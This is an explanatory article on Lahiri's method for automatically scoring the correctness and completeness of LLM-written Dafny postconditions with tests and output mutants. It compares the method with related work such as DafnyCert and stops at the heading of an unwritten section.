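# Shuvendu Lahiri's method for evaluating AI-written specifications in Dafny and similar languages

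## Why can a verified program still do the wrong thing?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Unlike testing, the proof covers every input that the specification permits. However, it does not show that the specification matches what the user wanted, so a program can pass verification and still do the wrong thing.

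Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft Research, calls the task of turning an informal request into a formal specification "user-intent formalization". *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposes a way to score such a specification automatically, using only tests and a program verifier.

### What a verifier proves

In a verification-aware language, programmers write specifications beside the code, and a tool called a verifier tries to prove that the two agree. Dafny, F* and Verus are examples. Dafny began at Microsoft Research and looks much like an ordinary programming language, with loops, arrays and methods (its word for procedures). Here is a small Dafny method that computes the absolute value of a number:

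```
method AbsoluteValue(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  if n < 0 { r := -n; } else { r := n; }
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is a postcondition, which the method must guarantee about its output when it finishes. A line starting with `requires` would be a precondition, which must hold before the method runs. Absolute value needs no precondition because every integer has an absolute value, but a method that finds the smallest element of an array needs one because an empty array has no smallest element. A method's caller must meet its preconditions and can then rely on its postconditions.

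Dafny checks a method without running it. It translates the code and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3. If Z3 proves the formulas, the code meets its specification for all permitted inputs. Z3 sometimes fails to find a proof that exists, especially when the code contains a loop. The programmer then has to supply hints, such as a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) includes a method that finds the smallest element of an array. Its body is five lines long and needs six lines of annotation, including the pre- and postconditions.

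The absolute-value method above still verifies if its whole body is replaced with `r := 0`, because the postcondition only requires that the result not be negative. The Dafny project's introductory guide uses the same substitution to show how weak this postcondition is. Adding a second postcondition, `ensures r == n || r == -n`, fixes the problem, since the two together allow exactly one answer for each input. According to the guide, Dafny replaces the burden of writing bug-free code with that of writing "bug-free annotations".

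A loose specification is sometimes deliberate. The course notes in the University of Maryland's *Getting Started with Dafny* include a method that may return any whole number from 0 to `n - 1`. One version returns half of `n` and another always returns 0, and both are correct because the caller is meant to accept any number in the range. The text of a postcondition doesn't show whether its author intended to leave that freedom.

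### Two readings of one request

Absolute value has an agreed meaning, but most requests to a programmer or a language model are vaguer. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, in which the task is to remove duplicates from a list. Given `[1,2,3,2,4]`, one programmer would keep one copy of each number and return `[1,2,3,4]`. Another would drop every number that occurs more than once and return `[1,3,4]`. The description fits both readings, but the problem's author meant the second.

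Each reading has its own specification. For `[1,2,3,4]`, a value must be in the result exactly when it is in the input, and no value may appear twice. For `[1,3,4]`, a value must be in the result exactly when it occurs once in the input. A programmer can write code for either reading and prove that it meets the matching specification. Verification would fail only if someone paired the code for one reading with the specification for the other. If a language model misreads the request and writes both the code and the specification, they will match each other but not what the user wanted. When Misu and colleagues gave GPT-4 this request as a Dafny task, it misread the request and wrote a specification that keeps one copy of each number.

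Endres and colleagues give two postconditions that GPT-4 wrote for the Python version, one for each reading. They present the one for `[1,3,4]` as a check that the user can recognise as the right intent. It rules out `[1,2,3,4]` by requiring every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. An empty list also passes, because it contains no numbers to check. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) returns to the example and adds the missing requirement that every number occurring once in the input must also be in the result. So even on a one-line task, a specification can formalize the wrong reading or formalize the right one too weakly.

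### Specifications that rule nothing out

The weakest specifications are vacuous, meaning that any result satisfies them. The standard example is the postcondition `ensures true`, and omitting the postcondition has the same effect. Dafny still proves that the method terminates and that it never divides by zero or reads past the end of an array, but it doesn't prove that the result is correct.

When Misu and colleagues tested language models in 2023, many of the methods that verified had weak or missing postconditions. They gave GPT-4 178 short programming problems with a plain request for a Dafny method, and it produced code that verified for 104 of them (58%) within five attempts. But 48 of those 104 methods had no postconditions. The researchers judged the postconditions of 34 of the other 56 strong enough to capture the task, so GPT-4 produced a verified method with an adequate specification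 for only 19% of the problems. When the prompt also included the method's signature and three test cases, fewer methods verified (95), and only 30 of them had postconditions.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, a January 2026 study of 110 Dafny programs, includes a case where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions of different strength on different attempts. The method body verified every time, and only the tests exposed the faulty postconditions. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for code containing errors. On two groups of structurally simple programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 specifications that followed the faulty code instead of the stated requirement, and 25 that were merely too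 weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), which grew out of work on a system that generates verified Dafny code, therefore measures acceptance by the verifier separately from faithfulness to the request.

### Scoring postconditions by running them

Lahiri worked with Endres and others on an earlier attempt to measure the quality of a specification. It dealt with ordinary languages, Python and Java, where a postcondition is an assertion that the computer can evaluate while the program runs. Each Python problem came with an English description, a set of tests, and a reference implementation that was assumed to be correct. The model that wrote the postcondition was never given the tests.

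Endres and colleagues counted a postcondition as correct if it held for the reference implementation on every test input. That alone would give full marks to `true`, so they added a measure of strength. They collected faulty implementations of the same problem, called code mutants, and computed

bug-completeness = (mutants that violate the postcondition on at least one test) / (all mutants).

The postcondition `true` scores 0, and a postcondition that every mutant violates scores 1. In the duplicates example, a mutant that keeps one copy of each number returns `[1,2,3,4]` instead of `[1,3,4]`, which violates the postcondition. A mutant that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

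Traditional mutation testing makes faulty programs, called mutants, by changing an operator or two in the correct code. Endres and colleagues thought these changes were a poor imitation of real bugs, so they had a language model write the mutants instead. For each problem, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 solutions, and they kept the ones that failed a test. It then wrote 200 more with instructions to include an error. When several mutants failed the same tests, they kept only one, which left about 55 for a typical problem and as few as 4 for some.

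They ran the trial on EvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with the same 164 problems and about 775 tests for each. GPT-4 did best of the three models they tried. When asked for a simple postcondition that captured one aspect of the task, it produced a correct one 77% of the time, and for 96% of the problems at least one of its ten attempts was correct. The correct postconditions caught 52% of the mutants on average. When the request wasn't limited to one aspect, GPT-4 was correct only 63% of the time, but its correct postconditions caught 85% of the mutants. Much of the difference comes from what the postconditions check. In a sample the researchers classified by hand, nearly half of the postconditions included a check on the type of the result, and these caught 27% of mutants on average. Those that included an arithmetic equality caught 89%.

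The team also tried 525 historical bugs from large Java projects. To catch a bug, a postcondition had to hold in every test of the repaired code and fail in at least one test of the buggy code. The models' postconditions caught 64 of the bugs, about one in eight.

These scores depend on the tests. When the researchers read 900 postconditions by hand, they found that only about 1% were incorrect but had passed because the tests missed a case. With HumanEval's original, much smaller test sets, the error in one of their measures for GPT-4 would have been 7%.

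### A set of Dafny specifications with human labels

The nearest thing to a Dafny benchmark was MBPP-DFY, which Misu and colleagues built from a Google collection of about 1,000 simple Python tasks. They excluded tasks that relied on Python-specific features and chose 228 of the rest at random. Two of the researchers wrote both the specifications and the verified code for 50 of these by hand, which took them about 220 hours even with Python solutions to work from. The team tested language models on the other 178.

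The most successful prompt had two stages. GPT-4 first saw three similar examples and drafted a method signature and postconditions. The researchers' software then used the draft to find the five closest matches among the 50 handwritten solutions, and GPT-4 used those as a guide to write the full method, with specification and code together. Within five attempts, GPT-4 produced a method that verified for 114 of the 178 problems, and all 114 had postconditions.

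Two of the researchers then independently read the verified methods and labelled each postcondition strong if it was precise enough to capture the intended outputs, weak if it also allowed other outputs, and wrong if GPT-4 had misunderstood the task. One weak postcondition, for a method that interleaves three sequences of equal length, specified the length of the result but not the order of its elements. The two readers agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 103 of the 114 strong, 3 weak and 8 wrong. The published set of 153 consists of those 103 and the 50 handwritten solutions.

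Lahiri objected that this procedure needs a person every time. If a new model writes a specification that differs from the one in the set, someone has to read it to tell whether it is worse or just phrased differently. The judgement is also subjective, and in his own trial he later found labels that were too generous.

### Four checks that fall short

Lahiri wanted a score that a machine could compute for a Dafny specification, and he considered four existing ways to get one.

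The simplest check is to run the tests on the code. This doesn't test the specification, which isn't used when the code runs. A correct program with the specification `ensures true` would pass, even though any output satisfies that specification.

Endres and colleagues ran specifications as code, which works for Python assertions but not for much of what people write in Dafny. One obstacle is the quantifier, which states that a property holds for all values of some kind, or for at least one. A Python assertion can loop over the elements of a list, but a Dafny quantifier can range over every integer, as in the Dafny guide's example that `k < k + 1` for all `k`. A solver proves this at once, while a program that tried the integers one by one would never finish. The other obstacle is the ghost variable, which exists only for the specification or the proof. The Dafny compiler erases it, so an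 assertion can't read its value when the program runs.

A third option is to use the verifier, instead of tests, to prove that the hidden reference implementation satisfies the new specification. Vacuous specifications also pass this check, since any code satisfies `true`. Good specifications may fail it, because proving non-trivial code usually requires loop invariants and lemmas that fit the specification, and nobody has written those for one that a model has just produced. According to the Dafny guide, it can be hard to tell whether the code and specification really don't match or the verifier just failed to find a proof.

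The remaining option is to compare the new specification with a hidden reference and pass it if the two are logically equivalent. Lahiri considers this test too strict. For the absolute-value method, `r >= 0` is incomplete but rules out every negative answer, while `true` rules out nothing. Neither is equivalent to the full specification, so both would fail, and a benchmark built this way could not show that a model's specification was mostly correct.

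Lahiri's 2024 method keeps the hidden tests but needs no reference implementation. It gives the verifier a known input and a fixed output and checks whether the specification accepts the pair. Because Dafny's verifier can already reason about quantifiers and ghost variables, the method can evaluate specifications that cannot be executed. It can also score a specification before anyone has written the code.

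## How does Lahiri's method score a specification?

Lahiri scores a specification on correctness and completeness. Correctness, which he also calls soundness, means that the specification accepts the right outputs. Completeness is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Both scores use the hidden validation tests, and his tool produces the wrong outputs by altering the expected ones.

### The two formulas

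The postcondition to be scored is φ(x, y), where x stands for the inputs of a Dafny method and y for its outputs. T is the set of validation tests, each a pair (i, o) of an input and its expected output.

Lahiri defines both scores with Hoare triples. The triple {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before the program C runs, then condition Q holds afterwards. When P is "true", the triple applies to every starting state.

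A postcondition is correct if the following triple holds for every test (i, o) in T:

{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

The program in the middle of the triple only sets the input to i and the output to o, so the triple holds exactly when the postcondition is true for that pair. For the absolute-value method, a test with input −3 and expected output 3 gives {true} n := −3; r := 3 {r ≥ 0}, which holds.

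For completeness, let T1 be the set of output mutants. These are pairs (i, o′) that keep a test's input but replace its expected output o with a different value o′. Lahiri's tool makes at most five for each input. T2 contains the mutants that the postcondition rejects, meaning those for which this triple does not hold:

{true} x := i; y := o′ {φ(x, y)}

The score is then

completeness = |T2| / |T1|.

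Suppose the altered outputs for the input −3 are 1, 5, 7, −2 and −4. The postcondition `r >= 0` rejects only the two negative numbers, so its completeness is 2/5, or 0.4. Adding the second postcondition, `r == n || r == -n`, raises the score to 1 because the specification then rejects all five outputs. Lahiri took the idea from mutation testing, but his mutants are altered output values, so his method doesn't need a set of faulty programs like the one Endres and colleagues collected.

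Neither score is enough alone. The postcondition `true` is correct on every test but has a completeness of 0, as with the measures that Endres and colleagues used. The postcondition `false`, which no output can satisfy, has a completeness of 1 because it rejects every mutant, but it fails the correctness check on the first test.

Lahiri's definition treats a specification as either correct or incorrect. In *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), including Lahiri, scored correctness as a fraction too, because a language model had written some of their tests and they couldn't be sure all the tests were right.

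### Turning a triple into a Dafny program

One task in MBPP-DFY asks for the elements that two arrays have in common. Here is the specification that GPT-4 wrote for it, with some variables renamed:

```
predicate InArray(a: array<int>, v: int)
  reads a
{ exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == v }

method SharedElements(a: array<int>, b: array<int>)
  returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall v :: v in result ==>
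            InArray(a, v) && InArray(b, v)
  ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |result| ==>
            result[p] != result[q]
```

`InArray(a, v)` means the value `v` is at some position `k` in the array `a`, and `==>` means "implies". The first postcondition requires every value in the result to be in both arrays, and the second requires that no value appear twice in the result. Misu and colleagues labelled this specification strong.

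Lahiri's tool keeps all of this and supplies a new method body. In the first test the inputs are `[3,4,5,6]` and `[5,7,4,10]` and the expected output is `[4,5]`, which gives the following body:

```
{
  var a1 := new int[] [3, 4, 5, 6];
  var b1 := new int[] [5, 7, 4, 10];
  assume {:axiom} a[..] == a1[..];
  assert a[0] == a1[0] && a[1] == a1[1]
      && a[2] == a1[2] && a[3] == a1[3];
  assume {:axiom} b[..] == b1[..];
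  assert b[0] == b1[0] && b[1] == b1[1]
      && b[2] == b1[2] && b[3] == b1[3];
  result := [4, 5];
}
```

A Dafny method can't assign new values to its own inputs, so the body builds the test arrays under other names. Each `assume` line makes the verifier assume that an input has the same contents as the matching test array. The last line assigns the expected output. Dafny then tries to prove that both postconditions hold at the end of the body. Here it succeeds, so the specification is correct on this test.

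The `assert` lines add no information, since they follow from the assumptions above them, but they help Z3 find the proof. To prove that 4 is in `a`, Z3 needs a position `k` where `a[k]` is 4. It doesn't try every integer. It looks for expressions in the problem that match a pattern such as `a[k]`, known as a trigger, and tries the positions that it finds in them. Without the assertion, none of `a[0]` to `a[3]` appears in the problem, so Z3 may have nothing to try. The assertion mentions all four, including `a[1]`, which is 4. (In Lahiri's printed listing, the first of these assertions compares `a` with the second test array. This must be a misprint, because the first elements are 3 and 5.)

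The formulas score only the postcondition. Any precondition in the specification stays in the program as one more assumption, and a bad one can distort the result. Suppose GPT-4 had added the precondition that `a` is empty. This would contradict the assumption that `a` holds four numbers. Because anything can be proved from a contradiction, Dafny would accept every output for this test, right or wrong, so the specification would pass the correctness check and reject no mutants.

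### Scoring the shared-elements specification

To test a wrong output, the tool changes only the last line of the body. With `result := [6]`, the proof fails because 6 isn't in the second array, so the specification gets credit for rejecting it. With `result := [4]` or `result := [5]`, the proof still succeeds because the value is in both arrays and appears only once. The first postcondition rules out unshared values but doesn't require the result to contain every shared value. As Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization*, even an empty list satisfies it. Replacing the first `==>` with `<==>` ("if and only if") corrects the specification.

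Lahiri reports a completeness of 0.6 for GPT-4's version. He doesn't list the mutants behind that figure, but it can probably be reconstructed from his rules. To alter an array, the tool either drops an element or inserts a random number at a random place. Dropping an element from `[4,5]` can only give `[4]` or `[5]`, and the specification accepts both. It rejects any output with an inserted number, because that number either isn't shared or repeats the 4 or the 5. If the five mutants included both `[4]` and `[5]`, the specification rejected the other three, which gives 3/5, or 0.6. The task's other two tests also have two shared elements each, so the same count would give an average of 0.6 over all three. The output `[6]` can't come from `[4,5]` by one of these changes, so it was probably an illustration.

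The table applies this reconstruction to three specifications, with made-up examples of the three insertions. All three specifications accept `[4,5]`.

| Specification | `[4]` | `[5]` | `[4,5,9]` | `[4,4,5]` | `[7,4,5]` | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | 0 |
| GPT-4's, with `==>` | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | 0.6 |
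| Corrected, with `<==>` | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 1 |

The middle score depends partly on which mutants the tool happens to draw. GPT-4's specification would have scored 0.8 on this test if the tool had drawn only one of `[4]` and `[5]`, and 1 if it had drawn neither. The specification would allow a program to return nothing, but with five different mutants it could not have scored below 0.6, because there are only two ways to drop an element.

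### Requests with more than one right answer

The request doesn't mention order, so `[5,4]` is as good an answer as `[4,5]`. The original Python test ignores order by converting both lists to sets before comparing them. The corrected specification accepts either order, and Lahiri's correctness check doesn't penalize this because it tests only whether the specification accepts `[4,5]`.

However, the check can't detect a specification that is too strict about order. The expected outputs in the three Dafny tests are `[4,5]`, `[3,4]` and `[13,14]`, all in ascending order. A specification with an added postcondition requiring ascending order would still pass every test and have a completeness of 1, although it would wrongly reject `[5,4]`.

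In an appendix, Lahiri considers a simpler check for completeness that needs no mutants:

{x = i ∧ φ(x, y)} skip {y = o}

Here `skip` is a program that does nothing, so the triple holds if o is the only output that the postcondition allows for the input i. A successful proof would rule out every other output for that input, instead of just five. But Lahiri has two objections. The check only gives a yes or a no, so GPT-4's specification, which rules out most wrong answers, would get 0, the same as `true`. The check is also too strict when a request has several right answers. The corrected specification would get 0 too, because it allows both `[4,5]` and `[5,4]`.

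Lahiri made completeness a fraction because an altered output may be another right answer. A good specification should accept such an output, and loses only part of its score for doing so.

A later tool uses a definition close to the one Lahiri rejected. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong only if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input. They assume that a method always returns the same output for the same input. By their definition, the corrected shared-elements specification is weak because it does not specify the order of the elements. They note that their labels describe only the specification, not whether it matches the request. A specification can therefore be strong by their definition and still allow the wrong output.

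### When the verifier fails to find a proof

The most doubtful step in Lahiri's method is its treatment of failed proofs. Since Z3 can miss a proof that exists, a failed proof normally means "unknown". This isn't a problem for the correctness check, which a specification passes only if the proofs succeed. For completeness, however, Lahiri counts every failed proof as a rejection. If a specification accepts a wrong output but Z3 doesn't find the proof, the output is counted as rejected, so these errors can only raise the completeness score.

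Lahiri raises this objection himself. He replies that his tool checks completeness only after Dafny has proved the specification correct on all the original tests. The proof for a mutant differs from one of those successful proofs in a single value. He conjectures, but doesn't test, that the reasoning would be nearly the same in most cases, so a failure "strongly indicates" a real rejection.

Requiring a specification to pass the original tests prevents the worst error. Without this requirement, a specification too hard for Dafny to handle at all would get a completeness of 1, because every proof would fail. This argument is weaker for Chen and colleagues, who also keep specifications that fail some of the tests.

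In the shared-elements example, the conjecture seems to hold. The assertions mention every position in both arrays, and changing the result doesn't affect those assertions. The proof for `[4]` needs nothing beyond what the proof for `[4,5]` already needed.

It looks less safe when the altered value needs a new witness, which is a particular value that makes an "exists" statement true. Suppose the request is for the smallest number above `n` that isn't prime, and the postcondition says only that the result isn't prime:

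```
ensures exists k :: 2 <= k < r && Divides(k, r)
```

Here `Divides(k, r)` means that `k` divides `r` exactly. For the input 7 the right output is 8, but the postcondition also accepts 9 because neither number is prime. To prove the postcondition for 8, Z3 needs a divisor such as 2, which a programmer could supply with the hint `assert Divides(2, r)`. That hint is false for 9, whose divisor is 3, so the proof fails and the tool counts 9 as rejected. If the altered outputs were 5, 7, 9, 10 and 12, the postcondition would reject only the primes, 5 and 7, for a completeness of 0.4, but the tool would also count 9 and report 0.6. Lahiri encountered missing witnesses, such as the divisors here, in his own trial.

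Silva and colleagues provide some evidence of how often Dafny fails to prove true statements. They used it to check whether specifications allow only one output for each input. Of the 587 specifications that do, Dafny initially failed to prove it for 72, or about 12%. These failures took a median of 3.7 seconds, so the researchers doubt that more time would have helped. Dafny proved all 72 when given more proof steps, typically about 32 lines. These proofs cover every permitted input, while each of Lahiri's covers one fixed input and output, so the 12% figure doesn't apply to his method. But the result does show that a failed proof alone is weak evidence that a statement is false.

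*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that handles failed proofs differently. It counts a wrong output as rejected only if Dafny proves that the output violates the specification. A failed proof therefore counts as acceptance, and any resulting error lowers the score instead of raising it. The paper presents this check only as an alternative to running the specification as code, and running the specification was about eight times faster in its comparison on ten programs.

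In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) treat a failed proof as inconclusive. They work with Verus, which verifies Rust programs. For each test, their software tries to prove either that the specification accepts the output or that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the software compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it on the test. Their terms are the reverse of Lahiri's, so a "sound" specification rejects wrong outputs and a "complete" one accepts right outputs.

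They often needed this fallback. In the postcondition tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, running the specification settled a large share of cases, and proof alone settled a smaller share. The tasks came from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and were much harder than finding shared elements. But the fallback works only for specifications that a computer can execute, the restriction Lahiri wanted to avoid.

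## What did the trial on Dafny specifications show?

Lahiri tried his method on MBPP-DFY to see whether its scores agreed with the human labels. His tool, a Python script of about 400 lines, reads a method's signature, tests and specification, writes a Dafny program for each check, and runs the verifier. It then averages the results over the tests. With three tests per task and up to five mutants per test, a specification is checked against at most 15 wrong outputs. At the time of the paper, the tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the set.

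How the tool alters an expected output depends on its type. The examples here are made up:

| Type of output | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | flip the value | `true` becomes `false` |
| Integer | add or subtract a random number from 1 to 10 | `125` becomes `118` |
| String | replace a character with a random one, or append a random one | `"cat"` becomes `"cut"` or `"cats"` |
| Array or sequence of integers | drop an element, or insert a random number at a random position | `[4,5]` becomes `[4]` or `[4,9,5]` |

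### Where the scores and labels agreed

The scores matched the labels for most specifications. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong had a completeness above 0.66, and those labelled weak had a completeness below it. Those labelled wrong failed the correctness check.

One of these was for task 572, which was to remove duplicates. GPT-4's specification requires the result to keep one copy of each number. Suppose a test has the input `[1,2,3,2,4]` and the expected output `[1,3,4]`. This output has no 2, so Dafny can't prove that the specification accepts it, and the specification fails.

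Task 61 is to count the substrings whose digits add up to the substring's length. GPT-4's specification requires only that the count not be negative. Misu and colleagues labelled it weak, and Lahiri's tool gave it a low completeness score. He doesn't report the score, but we can estimate it from the mutation rule. If the right count is 6, a mutant is negative only when the tool subtracts 7 or more, which is 4 of the 20 possible changes, so the specification would score about 0.2 on average.

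### Labels and tests that were wrong

Lahiri thought the human readers had judged at least three specifications too generously, including the shared-elements one, which had a completeness of 0.6. Another was for task 145, which asks for the largest difference between any two elements of an array. The specification requires the result to be at least as large as every difference, but not to equal one of them. For the array `[2,5,9]`, the right answer is 7, but the specification also accepts 8 or 1,000. It rejects every mutant that lowers the answer but none that raise it, so it should score about 0.5 if the tool adds as often as it subtracts.

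Task 161 asks for a method that removes the elements of one array from another. The specification requires every element of the result to be in the first array and not in the second. As in the task on shared elements, it does not require the result to include every such element. If the arrays are `[1,2,3,4]` and `[2]`, the right answer is `[1,3,4]`, but the specification also accepts `[1,3]` or an empty array. Changing `==>` to `<==>` fixes this. In all three cases the right answer satisfies the postconditions, which may be why the readers passed them.

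The correctness check also failed for some specifications labelled strong, including those for tasks 234, 240 and 445, because the tests were wrong. Misu and colleagues had miscopied values from the Python tests, so a test for task 234 gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, and one for task 445 had 31 instead of 32. They had corrected a couple of these errors by the time Lahiri finished the paper, but not the one in task 445. A failed check can therefore result from a bad test or a bad specification, and a person has to find out which.

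In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri says the trial found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones caused by copying errors. The 2024 paper lists three tasks with copying errors, and it places those errors in the tests rather than the specifications. Lahiri doesn't explain the difference.

### How strong is the evidence?

The paper has no table of scores against labels, so it doesn't show how many weak or wrong specifications the tool scored, but there were probably very few. The label file that Lahiri cites comes from GPT-4's run with the two-stage prompt. Of the 114 specifications in that run, only 3 were labelled weak and 8 wrong, so a tool that rated every specification strong would match 90% of the labels. If Lahiri used no other source of labels, his finding that weak specifications score below 0.66 is based on at most three cases.

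It is also unclear which specifications make up the 64. Tasks 572 and 61, labelled wrong and weak, must come from outside the set of 153, which contains only handwritten specifications and ones labelled strong. The conference version of the paper adds that the tool could verify the soundness of all 64 on their tests. If that is literally true, the 64 also exclude the specifications that failed the correctness check, and the total number that Lahiri tried is unknown. In a preprint abstract, Lahiri described close agreement with a dataset of roughly 150 specifications, a number that the conference abstract omits. He released the scripts, data and outputs in the public repository nl-2-postcond, so others should be able to compile the missing table.

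Lahiri gives no reason for setting the cutoff at 0.66. If he chose it after seeing the scores, it would fit these specifications better than new ones. For some methods, a slightly higher cutoff would also change the result. A Boolean output has only one possible mutant, so three tests can only give a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A specification that accepts the wrong answer on one of the three tests scores 0.667, just enough to count as strong.

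The rule for arrays has a more serious flaw. Dropping or inserting an element always changes the length, so a specification that fixes only the length rejects every mutant and has a completeness of 1. Misu and colleagues' weak specification for interleaving three sequences fixes only the length, so it should score 1, well above the line. Lahiri mentions no such exception, so his tool probably never scored it.

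In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri writes that output mutations should reflect natural mistakes that people and AI systems make. Returning the right elements in the wrong order is one such mistake, but his 2024 tool never produces it for arrays. Misreading a request can also change an output by more than one element. For the input `[1,2,2,3,3]`, the two readings of the duplicates request give `[1]` and `[1,2,3]`, and no single insertion turns one into the other.

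### Specifications that Dafny could not check

The tool left out 89 of the 153 specifications. Lahiri blames many of these omissions on the tool's use of text patterns instead of a proper parser to read Dafny files. It couldn't handle two-dimensional arrays, for instance. He expected better parsing to solve this. The harder problem was that Dafny sometimes failed to prove that a correct specification accepted a correct output. He doesn't say how many omissions each problem caused.

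One obstacle is recursion. Task 105 asks for the number of true values in an array, and its specification relies on a function that calls itself on the rest of the array. A simplified version looks like this:

```
function CountTrue(s: seq<bool>): nat
{
  if |s| == 0 then 0
  else (if s[0] then 1 else 0) + CountTrue(s[1..])
}
```

To prove that `[true,false,true]` contains two true values, Dafny has to replace `CountTrue` with its definition four times, once for each element and once for the empty sequence at the end. Dafny limits these replacements through a setting called fuel, since a solver could otherwise expand a recursive definition forever. The limit causes little trouble in an ordinary proof about a loop, because each pass deals with one element and a single replacement is enough to relate the new count to the old one. A test with a fixed array has no loop, and the number of replacements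 it needs grows with the length of the array.

Quantifiers cause a similar problem. Task 3 is to decide whether a number is non-prime, which the specification defines as being divisible by some smaller number greater than 1. To confirm that "false" is the right answer for 97, Dafny has to show that none of the 95 numbers from 2 to 96 divides it. In a proof about a loop, the invariant records which divisors earlier passes have ruled out, so each pass has to rule out only one more. When the tool checks a fixed input and output, there is no invariant, so the solver must consider all 95 numbers.

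Lahiri had already solved part of the problem by using assertions that mention every position in an array, as in the shared-elements program. He was also working on supplying the fuel and the array positions automatically. That would help with task 105, but the possible divisors of 97 aren't positions in an array.

These failures can make a correct specification look wrong, because the correctness check requires a proof for every test. Leaving such specifications out avoids that error but biases the trial towards those that Dafny can easily check. A computer could settle both examples almost instantly by running them, since the array and the range of possible divisors are finite. The paper doesn't report how many of the 64 specifications a computer could not run.

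### Labels with certificates

In *DafnyCert*, published in November 2026, Silva and colleagues instead give each label a certificate, a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny. Unlike Lahiri, they need a verified implementation of the method but no tests.

To prove that a specification allows only one output for each input, a certificate of strength contains a new method that calls the original one twice with equal inputs and promises equal results. For the absolute-value method, it would look roughly like this:

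```
method Check(n1: int, n2: int) returns (r1: int, r2: int)
  requires n1 == n2
  ensures r1 == r2
{
  r1 := AbsoluteValue(n1);
  r2 := AbsoluteValue(n2);
}
```

When Dafny verifies a call, it uses only the called method's specification, not its body. If the only postcondition is `r >= 0`, the two results could be 3 and 5, so the proof fails. Adding the second postcondition, `r == n || r == -n`, forces the results to be equal, and the proof succeeds.

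To show that a specification is weak, Silva and colleagues require a certificate containing a second implementation that Dafny verifies against the same specification, and an input for which the two implementations return different results. They don't accept a failed proof as evidence. In one example, a method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with `result := 0`, which still verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

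DafnyCert finds alternative implementations by making small changes to the original code. It uses a tool that Amaral, Mendes and Campos built to reveal weak specifications (*MutDafny*, 2025). In the shared-elements method, for example, they delete the block of code that adds elements to the result, and Dafny still verifies the method. But some changes don't affect what a program does, so a changed program that verifies doesn't prove that the specification is weak. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 such programs by hand and found five weak specifications. DafnyCert automates this step by running the original and the changed program on up to 200 inputs and looking for a difference.

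Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 methods and obtained certificates for 91% of them automatically. They wrote four of the remaining 340 certificates themselves, and an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the other 336. The same validator checked every certificate, so the labels don't depend on trusting the agent.

Of these methods, 218 came from Misu and colleagues' work. This group is wider than MBPP-DFY because it includes methods that GPT-4 and an older Google model, PaLM 2, wrote in response to several prompts. The certificates contradicted the human label for 20 of the 218, or 9%. In 19 of those cases, the human readers had called a specification strong although it allowed more than one output. Those 19 are about one in ten of the 185 specifications they had labelled strong. Lahiri's corrections to the labels also downgraded specifications that had been called strong.

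The label in the remaining case changed from weak to strong. The specification allowed exactly one output for each input, but not the one the task asked for. Silva and colleagues therefore consider the original "weak" label appropriate for judging the specification against the request.

Some of the other 19 labels may be defensible too, because a request can have several right answers. For example, a request for shared elements can be met by returning them in any order. So at most 19 of the specifications labelled strong were too weak for their tasks.

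Labels based on how a language model produced a specification were far less reliable. The other 3,692 methods came from VeriEquivBench, a collection of programming problems. For each problem, a model wrote one specification meant to be strong and another meant to be weak. Among files with a single method, Silva and colleagues certified 252 (70%) of the 359 "strong" specifications as weak.

Their work on the human-labelled group is also relevant to the gap in Lahiri's rule for arrays. MutDafny's original set of changes missed some weak specifications, so the researchers studied the methods with those specifications and added nine new kinds of change. Without these, the search would have missed 8 of the 50 weak specifications it found in this group. Finding almost all of the 8 depended on changes that reorder elements.

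### Using a mutation score as a fallback

When DafnyCert finds no certificate, it scores the specification by the share of changed programs that fail to verify, a measure similar to Lahiri's completeness. It calls the specification strong only if all of the changed programs fail. Silva and colleagues tested this fallback on 324 methods, using the certificates they later obtained as the correct answers.

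The method's labels matched the certified ones little better than chance, with a correlation of 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 72 strong specifications, 61 scored below 100% because they correctly accepted some changed programs that behaved exactly like the original. Another 21 specifications scored 100% but were weak. A threshold of 83% would have raised the correlation to 0.70, but the researchers didn't adopt it because they could identify it only by looking at the certified labels.

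This result doesn't apply directly to Lahiri's score, because the 324 methods were the hardest for DafnyCert and the fallback changes code, whereas Lahiri changes outputs. His mutants always differ from the expected output, so he avoids the problem of programs that behave identically, although a mutant can still be another right answer. The choice of threshold matters for both scores, however. On the 324 methods, it determined whether the score was nearly useless or fairly good, and Lahiri doesn't report testing his 0.66 threshold on new specifications.

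## How has later work used and changed the method?

### Choosing training data

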